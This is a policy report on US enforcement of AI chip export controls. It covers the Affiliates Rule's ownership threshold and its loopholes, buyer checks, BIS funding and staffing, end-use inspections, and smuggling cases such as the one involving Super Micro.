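The Affiliates Rule would replace part of the seller's judgement with a calculation of ownership. An exporter would have to work out whether listed parties own at least half of a foreign company, counting stakes held through other companies as well as direct ones. The stakes of different listed owners are added together, so 30% and 20% would be enough, according to National Law Review. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the whole company, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

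Liability under the rule is strict. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) warns that an exporter that did not know about a listed owner can ask for a lighter penalty but has no complete defence. BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a company, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

### How a 49% stake escapes

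Suppose a listed Chinese company owns half of a cloud company in Japan, and a Japanese businessman owns the other half. With the Affiliates Rule in force, anyone selling controlled goods to the cloud company would need the same licence as for a sale to its listed owner. If the listed company then sold 1% of the cloud company to the businessman, its stake would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer apply. The listed company might still appoint most of the cloud company's directors, fund it with loans and be its only customer.

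If the remaining 1% went to a second listed company instead, the two listed stakes would add up to 50% and the rule would apply as before. To avoid the rule, the listed company therefore needs a partner that isn't listed, but it can give up very little of its stake.

Chains of ownership produce stranger results, because the rule treats any company it covers as if that company were itself listed. Suppose the listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the cloud company. The rule covers the holding company and therefore the cloud company, although the listed company's economic share of the cloud company is only 25%. If the listed company instead owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the cloud company, its economic share is 49%, but the rule covers neither company.

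An exporter who discovers the 49% stake knows its exact size, so Red Flag 29 does not require a licence. National Law Review advises that such influence may still deserve closer inquiry, but this leaves the decision to the seller. The test for Chinese headquarters may not apply either, because the majority owner is Japanese and the business is in Japan.

The Wall Street Journal found that Inspur owns one third of Aivres's parent company, which puts the parent below the 50% threshold unless other listed parties own enough to make up the difference. The rule would not cover Aivres in any case, because it exempts American companies, even those that a listed party owns entirely.

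None of this is in force during the suspension, which BIS extended on 9 November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the text has not changed and that the restrictions will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the date matches the trade truce with China, under which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The rule's future thus depends at least as much on trade negotiations as on how well it would work. Crowell & Moring also advise that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension, so an exporter still cannot ignore a listed shareholder.

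### Headquarters and ultimate parents

For AI chips, BIS can also rely on the licence requirement for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement still applies when a Beijing company orders through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, even if the subsidiary has a new name.

The May 2026 guidance restated that requirement. Miller & Chevalier describe it as a reminder that the older rules still applied even though the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance created no new duty for companies selling to foreign subsidiaries, but it made it harder for them to excuse violations by claiming confusion over the dropped rule.

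The rule of 19 November 2026 added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Before then, a seller could ship to a locally owned Malaysian company without a licence if the company's papers looked right. The requirement addresses shell companies that use new names more directly than any list of restricted companies, because BIS can examine an unknown buyer before the sale without first having to discover a problem.

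According to MeriTalk, the rule's threshold for data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese companies is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across one data centre or several linked ones. Roughly 760 H100s, each rated at about 15,800, would reach it. The racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech hold three times as many chips, and more powerful ones. Data centres and their suppliers must check who owns and controls their customers. Existing data centres that serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

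A billing address can conceal where a customer is based. Nvidia used to break down its sales by where it sent the bill, but in November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. The switch added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to customers in China, CBS News reports. This shows that Nvidia can sort its customers by headquarters. The $7.9 billion is not a measure of smuggling, because Nvidia can sell many less powerful products to Chinese customers without a licence.

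The following table applies both tests to the companies described above.

| Company | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters and parent test |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Does not apply to an American company | No Chinese parent alleged; the exports to China needed a licence anyway |
| Aivres | Does not apply to an American company | Applies to deliveries abroad, but not to purchases inside the United States |
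| RiCloud AI | Does not apply to an American company | Same as for Aivres |
| New Matrix and Maginfra | Applies only if listed parties own at least half, which the reporting does not establish | Applies; the Commerce Department approved both companies |

By this comparison, American companies make the most useful fronts. They can buy chips in the United States without a licence, and a front run by US residents could try to use the November rule's exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent. The exemption requires monthly reports, which would at least give investigators dated statements to check against what happened to the goods.

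Smugglers can also move to countries outside the five, where the licence requirement again depends on the buyer's parent company or on what the seller knows. An organiser can keep the Chinese connection out of the paperwork there by finding a local resident to act as the owner.

### What closer checks would find

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough KYC check for high-risk sales. The seller would ask for the buyer's registration number, its full ownership structure with percentages, the names of its directors and executives, the intended use of the chips and the address of the data centre. The seller would screen the people and parent companies as well as the buyer. Because doing this by hand takes a lot of work, they suggest using software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted parties.

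The New York Times used one such tool, WireScreen, to connect New Matrix's owners with Wise Road. For its report on RiCloud AI and Aivres, CBS News asked C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces smuggling through public data, to examine corporate filings and ownership records. In all of these cases, the researchers found the Chinese connection without needing secret documents.

That finding is a reason not to rely on software alone. Nvidia could easily have known who owned Aivres and RiCloud AI, and may well have known, but no rule prohibited the sales. The government itself approved New Matrix. A better search would have given the seller or the licensing officer more facts, but would not have required either to refuse.

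An ownership search would not have caught Janford either, but for a different reason. It would have returned two owners who lived in the United States, and prosecutors have not alleged that a listed company was behind them. A more careful organiser can use a nominee, someone who appears as the owner but holds the shares for another person or company under a private agreement. In the cloud company example, the Japanese businessman might be holding his 51% for the listed company, which would then really own the whole business, though the share register would still show it owning only 49%.

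Public registers often don't name a company's real owner. Singapore and Hong Kong require companies to keep a record of the people who ultimately control them, but these records are not public. Delaware, the most popular American state for incorporation, does not ask for the owners' names when someone forms a company. Commercial platforms cannot search closed records. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that incomplete or outdated data can hide a sophisticated buyer.

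They rate enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective, meaning that the checks provide real assurance but a sophisticated actor can get around them. They give a low rating to comparing an order with the buyer's line of business, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order. These ratings are their judgement, since nobody has tested the methods on a sample of known shell companies. A check before the sale also cannot reveal what the buyer does afterwards.

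Nvidia offers some evidence that screening works. After prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company, Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks despite several attempts and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own sales. But a refusal delays smugglers and forces them to find another supplier, who may charge more or ask harder questions.

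A seller that suspects a customer can also help investigators by reporting it. 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker, told its shareholders in a letter that prosecutors in Los Angeles had subpoenaed its American business about a customer it had reported. CBS News found records linking the company to Lui, whose firm is listed on 2CRSi's website as an authorised partner. Nobody has accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing. Its American revenue has since fallen from $201 million to $4.7 million in a year. The letter does not explain the fall, but a seller that depends on a few large customers risks losing much of its revenue if it questions them.

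### The cost to honest small buyers

Closer checks are expensive for exporters and can delay their customers' orders. *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* advises exporters preparing for the Affiliates Rule to budget for screening software, collect ownership information and rewrite their contracts and end-user certificates. If they have concerns about a customer, it says they should decide whether to seek a licence or end the relationship. If an exporter cannot determine who owns a customer, BIS may expect it to apply for a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Miller & Chevalier report that BIS has been processing applications more slowly on average, so a small buyer could wait months for a single server.

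A seller may find it cheaper to refuse a small order than to check the buyer. This is most likely to hurt genuine start-ups, which look like shell companies on paper because they are new, have few staff and no audited accounts, and often use a rented or shared address. An honest family business may never have needed an ownership chart, while the organisers of a shell can prepare a tidy one in advance.

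If shells are rare, even an accurate check would mostly flag honest buyers. If 10 of 1,000 new customers were shells, a check that caught eight of them but also flagged 5% of the honest companies would flag about 58 companies, of which about 50 would be honest. Each of those honest companies would have to produce more documents, wait for a licence or look for another supplier.

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve the heavier checks for sales with abnormal features, and they suggest that BIS could define mandatory checks by the number of chips a customer buys in a year. A threshold would spare the buyer of one or two cards, although smugglers could split an order among several shells. The expense is easier to justify for large orders. RiCloud AI's lease to the whisky company works out at $400,000 per server, and sending someone to inspect a buyer's office costs a small fraction of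 that.

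## The budget, staff and computer systems of export enforcement

To check buyers more closely, officials must read ownership records, visit offices and follow up on sellers' reports. Much of this work falls to BIS's enforcement arm, which had 299 funded positions in 2026. Its budget is growing quickly. How much the extra money helps will depend on how fast BIS can fill the positions and whether its analysts can search the records they already have.

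### Where the growth went

GAO counted 403 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in 2024. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247 over the same period. Annual funding roughly doubled to $191 million, a 52% increase after inflation.

Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that does not handle exports. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which joined BIS in 2022, works to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American supply chains. Its main project is a rule barring Chinese and Russian technology from internet-connected cars. Export licensing and enforcement together gained only 77 positions, nearly all of them in enforcement.

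The licensing unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to 174. The unit also took over the licensing of some firearms exports from the State Department. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the State Department transferred none of its staff or money for the task. Since January 2025 the unit has also run more than a dozen investigations into whether imports threaten national security, many of which led to tariffs.

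Enforcement has received most of the new money since then. Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the current figures in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* gives the enforcement figures for 2024 and the number of officers abroad as of 2025.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
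|---|---|---|---|
| BIS in total | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement arm | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (in 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The request would add 370 enforcement positions. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists among them, at a cost of nearly $152 million. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports another 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases. These three groups total 370, so the 40 extra officials abroad are presumably among them.

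BIS also wants 38 more engineers in its licensing unit. They would determine whether the goods in a case needed a licence and explain this in court. In 2025 the bureau had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 criminal investigators.

### Funded positions and the people in them

At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant, which left about 533 employees. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg News story carried by Transport Topics in spring 2026, reports that the headcount had since fallen by 101, or 19%, which would leave about 430.

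BIS wants 1,077 positions for 2027. Subtracting the requested increases gives roughly 630 funded positions in 2026, which would mean that about a third of the bureau's positions were vacant in the spring. At that time, BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. Its latest annual report mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel during 2026 but gives no number. Kessler's figure of 299 also counts positions, so the number of people investigating cases may be considerably lower.

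The licensing unit lost nearly a fifth of its staff in little more than a year, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of its twelve most senior jobs changed hands. Another office, which had worked with allied governments on export controls, lost all its staff. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Even if that is true, new recruits cannot quickly replace the lost experience. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade, under presidents of both parties.

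Licences now take longer than a few years ago. The *Annual Report to Congress* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an average of 62 days for 2025, across about 30,500 applications. BIS considers this fast, because the legal benchmark is 90 days and the 2024 average was 60. But in fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days, and BIS processed about 7,000 more applications than in 2025. An average for completed applications also leaves out those still waiting. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, found that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan.

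Staff losses are only one possible cause. Companies submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, a government shutdown lasted 43 days, and licensing officers were told early in the year to suspend processing. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler also insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The person familiar with the bureau's operations acknowledged tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog. If decisions do have to wait for the under secretary's review, hiring more licensing officers will not speed them up much.

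The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries adds to the queue of licence applications. In Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, trade lawyers complain that the 2027 budget request contains nothing to reduce the backlog or improve guidance for exporters.

### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

The administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, the last time the bureau sought a large increase. The House bill matched the request, according to Axios' *House GOP releases commerce justice science bill* (2025), but Senate appropriators offered $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. BIS had asked for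 226 more enforcement positions, but the increase was 52, according to Kessler's figures.

The two chambers are closer together on the 2027 request. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* provides the full $450 million. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 along party lines on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million, nearly twice what the committee proposed for 2026.

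Neither bill is law, and the Senate text, dated 12 November, is a draft for the committee to amend. BIS meanwhile depends on a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September, after Congress had finished none of its 12 annual spending bills. The stopgap generally holds agencies at their current funding until 11 December, according to Boston 25 News' *House passes short-term funding bill to avoid a shutdown before the election*. So at the beginning of December 2026, Congress had not funded any of the 370 extra positions.

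Both committees support a large increase for BIS, so the main risk to that increase is the dispute over the rest of the budget. Republicans want hundreds of billions of dollars more for the military and cuts to most other programmes, which Democrats reject. If that dispute leads to further stopgap funding bills, BIS could operate at its 2026 funding level for much of fiscal 2027.

### Cases per investigator

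In its 2026 budget request, BIS reported that each of its field agents was handling 23 cases on average, though another part of the document gives the figure as 26 cases plus 19 leads. BIS said that agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who work on similar export cases typically have 6 to 10. It made this comparison to support its request for money, and the comparison is rough because a case can be anything from one false declaration to a conspiracy across several countries. But even if the figures were far off, BIS's agents would still have more cases than their counterparts, and Kessler told Congress in 2026 that they still had more cases and leads than they could handle.

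BIS promised that 193 more agents would bring the average caseload down from 23 to between 6 and 10. With 23 cases each, its 150 or so investigators would have had about 3,450 cases. Dividing these among 343 people gives about ten each, the top of the promised range, assuming the new agents open no cases of their own.

It is also unclear how BIS decides how many people it needs. GAO found that the bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. BIS could not explain what happened to the plan because the employees who worked on it had left. The bureau counts licences, inspections and enforcement actions, but these counts do not show how long each task takes. It told GAO it used a staffing model in 2024 but did not provide the model. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a new long-term plan.

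Kessler did not provide a calculation either. He testified that the enforcement arm should be "orders of magnitude larger", but asked for slightly more than twice as many positions. The caseload figures are a good reason to hire more agents, but they do not show that 669 positions is the right number.

### Searching for shipments by hand

BIS learned of the warehouse in Operation Gatekeeper from someone in the supply chain. Its analysts can also search US export records for suspicious shipments, but CSIS, which interviewed more than 50 officials, executives and technology experts, found that identifying them this way is very difficult.

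To check whether a new company in Malaysia was reselling servers to China, an analyst would search the main trade database, which holds tens of billions of records. Parts of the database crashed so often that the same query could return different results when run twice. The analyst would then download the results into an old version of Microsoft Excel. Even the current version holds only about a million rows per sheet. The analyst could sort the shipments by product, buyer or address, and look up the buyer's owners on Google. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

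BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system but keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website. GAO found that the other departments that review licences had trouble getting these reports. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended denying a licence simply to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS would share more information.

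A spreadsheet also works poorly when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. If two companies share a telephone number but appear in different files, and only one entry includes the country code, sorting the rows will not reveal the match. Chinese companies are also hard to match because their names can appear in Chinese characters or in several Latin spellings. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a former official told congressional staff that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

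The subcommittee's staff watched a demonstration of the bureau's systems in August 2024 and concluded that every problem CSIS had described was still present. The core systems dated from 2006. In February 2026 the head of enforcement told Congress that BIS planned to prioritise advanced analytics, along with more staff, training and international partnerships, when spending new money (Peters, 2026). He did not describe a finished system.

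### What joined records would reveal

CSIS proposed linking the government's records to corporate registers, foreign customs data and other sources, and using software to map the connections between companies, people, addresses, telephone numbers and shipments. In CSIS's example, an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" has the same telephone number as a company that supplies engines to the Russian military. A person comparing two spreadsheets could easily miss the shared number, but the software could find it automatically and alert an analyst.

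The same method might have helped when New Matrix, the company with the unfinished office in Beijing, applied to buy H200 chips. The software could have flagged the links between New Matrix's owners and Wise Road, the fund on the Entity List, to the licensing officer. BIS may have known about these links and approved the licence anyway, but a flag would at least have ensured that someone considered them.

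Linked data could also reveal changes after a sale. If a Chinese company bought a licensed data centre in Malaysia, the system could alert the officer who had approved the licence. Malaysian customs records, where BIS can obtain them, might show a server leaving for China a few weeks after it arrived. BIS's own trade data cannot show this because it covers only direct exports from the United States.

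Some schemes would still escape detection. Linking databases does not correct false statements in them, such as the export filings in Operation Gatekeeper that listed the chips as "adapters". Software might have flagged those filings for their blank classification field, but it would probably have flagged many honest shipments too. It would also tend to miss nominee owners and sales between American companies.

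CSIS estimated that better technology could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Spending 80% of their time on analysis instead of 20% would make them four times as productive, and the rest of the gain would have to come from software that does part of the analysis. The estimate was not based on a trial at BIS.

### Agents, software, intelligence or simpler rules

In 2022 CSIS estimated that the new technology and the staff to run it would cost about $25 million a year for five years. It recommended another $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure offices, for a total of $44.6 million. CSIS calculated these figures just after the first AI chip controls came into force, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they do show how priorities have changed. Congress increased BIS's funding by almost the same amount, $44 million, between fiscal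 2024 and 2026, but about $36 million of that went to the enforcement arm. Bloomberg reported that most of the new money was for enforcement staff.

CSIS included the 48 positions because better analysis creates more work for investigators. Software can identify more companies that are likely to be shells, but someone still has to visit their offices, interview suppliers and obtain bank records to prove that they broke the law. Even with poor tools, analysts were already finding more companies to inspect than staff could visit.

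In 2025, about 150 agents had 19 leads each, or roughly 2,850 in total. If the number of leads grew fivefold, in line with the lower end of CSIS's productivity estimate, and BIS hired all 290 more agents it has requested, each agent would have about 32. Better software could rank the leads and discard weak ones, which should reduce the time agents waste, but it cannot replace the agents.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that more agents would pay for themselves. Mondaq quotes him as telling Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. The return varies widely by year. In fiscal 2024 the enforcement arm cost $86 million and imposed less than $12 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, though the total was far higher in 2025. The largest penalties also come from established companies such as Cadence, while a shell company may have no money left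 to pay a fine. Fines are therefore a poor measure of how many chips the agents stop.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024) reports that Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement, asked for both more agents and better software. The 2027 budget request puts more weight on agents. It includes 290 of them and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. Starting with agents is reasonable, given how many leads each one already has. But unless the analysts also get better tools, the agents will continue to depend largely on informants, tips from companies and luck.

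Intelligence agencies could provide some of the missing analysis sooner. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) proposes placing intelligence experts alongside BIS's legal and technical staff. The two sides already cooperate case by case. The article argues that permanent teams could look for smuggling routes before chips move, whereas BIS now mostly investigates afterwards. For instance, an intercepted message could identify the real customer behind a nominee.

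Prosecutors may be unable to use such a message in court without exposing how an agency obtained it. BIS can still use it to refuse a licence or decide where to send an agent, who can then collect evidence that a court will accept. CNAS also acknowledges that even with intelligence support, BIS would eventually need a larger budget, secure facilities and classified workstations.

CNAS prioritises consistent enforcement of existing rules over writing new ones. In its 2026 budget request, BIS planned to remove unnecessary licence requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions. Removing requirements would help most where licensing officers spend time on routine sales to well-known buyers. But BIS can examine an unknown buyer before delivery only when the sale needs a licence, and in November 2026 the bureau chose to require more licences. Making the rules clearer involves less of a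 trade-off. A requirement that covers every shipment to Malaysia is easier for sellers to apply, and for software to check, than one that depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's customers.

The Senate subcommittee's staff thought BIS could also demand more from companies. They found that BIS did not require semiconductor manufacturers to include particular checks in their compliance programmes or to have outsiders review those programmes. Such requirements would cost the government relatively little, although BIS would need people to enforce them.

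### The delay between money and results

New funding often arrives late. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but Trump did not sign the bill containing BIS's appropriation until 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). BIS also allows for slow recruitment in its plans. It requested 226 enforcement positions that year but budgeted for the equivalent of 176 full-time staff.

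A new special agent needs a background investigation and a security clearance, which can take months. Basic training for federal criminal investigators lasts about three months, and the agent must then learn export law and how to trace a shipment through several countries. Experienced agents do much of this teaching, which leaves them less time for their own cases. An officer going abroad also needs a post at an embassy or consulate and the host government's agreement.

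BIS can shorten the process by hiring investigators from other agencies, though they too have to learn the export rules. New software also takes time, because BIS must buy it, connect it to systems from 2006 and get permission to use other agencies' data. If Congress passes the 2027 increase this winter, many of the new agents probably won't lead their own cases until 2028.

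## Inspecting chips after they have been shipped

BIS can use export records and tips to flag buyers that look suspicious, but it generally has to send someone to check whether a server is still where it should be. It recorded 2,988 of these end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, across all the goods it controls.

### The five steps of an end-use check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns exports diverted to Russia and Belarus, divides the procedure for a check into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. During targeting, export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and ask a supervisor to approve a check.

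To schedule the visit, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The inspector then agrees on a date with the US embassy and the host government. The inspector is usually an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, but BIS can send two special agents from the United States to countries outside any officer's area. The specialist also asks the exporter for documents such as the licence, the invoice and pictures of the product, so that the inspector knows what to look for, though exporters do not have to provide them.

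During the inspection, the officer visits the place where the goods should be, checks that they are there and being used properly, and collects evidence. Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist should enter the results in BIS's case management system within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The last step, reporting, depends on the rating.

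| Rating | When it applies | What BIS should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and uses them as the licence and the regulations allow | Nothing further |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place | Put the buyer on the watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or nobody could find it | Put the buyer on the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

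BIS uses its internal watch list to screen licence applications more closely. The Unverified List is public, so it also warns exporters. A company that has resold its servers may prefer an unverified rating to an unfavourable one, because ignoring the request for a visit does not automatically lead to an investigation.

### Host governments and advance notice

American officers have no right to enter buildings abroad, so an inspection needs the company's consent and at least the tolerance of its government. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and can block them by failing to do so. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to discourage such delays. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can start the process for the Entity List. Checks on exports to China and Hong Kong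 rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, though the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably accounts for some of the increase.

Other governments can also investigate. Thai officials, for example, have legal powers in Thailand that American inspectors lack. In November 2026, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to look closely at data centres importing advanced chips and to act if they sent the chips on to other countries, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

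Advance notice gives the company time to have its inventory ready and makes the officer less likely to travel to another country only to find the site closed. But a company that no longer has its servers can use the time to borrow some, set up replicas or invent a reason to postpone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the buyer's compliance history and the risk. Unannounced visits would still need the host government's permission. BIS could require buyers to consent to such visits as a condition of a licence, but it has no such leverage over sales that don't need one.

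### The odds of a visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's other audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), compares the number of exports to China and Hong Kong with the number of post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for them. The last two columns of the table show the odds that a given shipment would be selected if BIS chose at random.

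| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks | Chance that BIS checks any of 100 shipments | Shipments needed for an even chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.5% | 12,900 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.4% | 17,100 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.3% | 22,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1.2% | 5,600 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1.0% | 7,100 |

In 2024 the chance that BIS would check any one shipment, *p*, was 174 divided by 1,786,369, or about 1 in 10,300. The chance that it checks at least one of *n* shipments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 shipments and 50% for about 7,100. A smuggler who put one $500,000 server in each shipment could send about $3.5 billion worth of servers before the chance of even one check reached 50%.

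The real odds are better because BIS looks for risky shipments. In its reply to the Russia audit, the bureau objected to comparisons with all US exports, arguing that most are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, do not warrant a check. If its specialists could narrow the exports of 2024 to 20,000 suspicious shipments, the same 174 checks would cover 0.87% of them. A smuggler with 100 shipments in that group would have a 58% chance of at least one check, and one with about 80 would have an even chance. An officer who finds an empty office also has reason to doubt everything the company bought, not just the shipment that prompted the visit.

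However, targeting inspections at suspicious shipments helps only if the smuggler's shipments are among them. A shell company with a plausible business and consistent papers may never raise suspicion.

The figures are also of little use for judging the usual smuggling routes for AI chips, because they cover all goods and count only exports declared for China or Hong Kong. When a smuggler sends servers through Malaysia or Thailand, US records list the export under that country, and a check there does not appear in the China figures. The odds for those shipments could be higher or lower than the table suggests. The Russia audit is closer to the AI chip problem in this respect. BIS generally refuses licences for sensitive goods going to Russia, so its specialists concentrate on shipments that someone might forward there from another country.

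### How BIS chooses and follows up

BIS has written guidelines on which transactions count as high-risk. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks and found that most did not know about the guidelines or did not use them. One specialist searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None of them assessed risk or recorded the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could later tell whether they had overlooked more serious cases. A smuggler can resell servers within weeks, so even a search of the past 12 months may find a suspicious sale long after the goods have gone.

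Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The bureau cites the combined share, almost 20%, as evidence that its checks are effective. The share suggests that specialists were finding companies worth visiting, but it does not show how many violators they missed. In most of these 132 cases, the officer could not complete the check.

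BIS was often slow to act on the results. It should have put all 94 unverified parties on its watch list within days, but did so promptly for only 26. It took more than a year to add another 23, including one that took 706 days, and it never added 15. BIS added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. It also nominated only eight for the public Unverified List. One company had not responded to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

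The China audit found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were still open in the case management system. BIS had never conducted 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. It had conducted most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure on time, and 38 had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, BIS failed to open investigative leads after five checks or to put Chinese parties on the watch list after 13.

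According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS managers did not know about these cases until the auditors found them. The case management system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS plans to replace the system rather than add reminders to it. The missed and unfinished checks are a small part of the total, but they waste scarce inspections because BIS had already selected these shipments as worth a visit.

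BIS accepted both recommendations of the China audit, which call for supervisors to monitor each check and report to the head of enforcement. It rejected the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" on China, arguing that the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement work. It also attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. Most of the audited period does fall under that administration, but the inspector general had reported similar problems in March 2020, before that administration took office. BIS promised better procedures then, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data.

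BIS accepted four of the six recommendations on Russia and Belarus. It declined to study the cost of automated tools because it was already working on them, subject to funding. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that an arbitrary number would encourage staff to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. A quota could make staff rush, but the recommendation was to work out how many checks the risk requires. Without that assessment, Congress has little basis for deciding how many officers to fund.

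### Super Micro and the replica servers

An inspector who reaches the right building can still draw the wrong conclusion. The clearest example is the case against three men associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the March 2026 indictment.

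Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers for which brokers had already found customers in China. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's premises in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them for China. Company-1's purchases totalled $2.5 billion, but prosecutors give a figure for the servers diverted to China only for April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there.

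Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies the indictment's Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and Alibaba as one of the final customers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities had not publicly accused either when the article appeared. Alibaba denied involvement and any business relationship with OBON. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose listed telephone number was disconnected.

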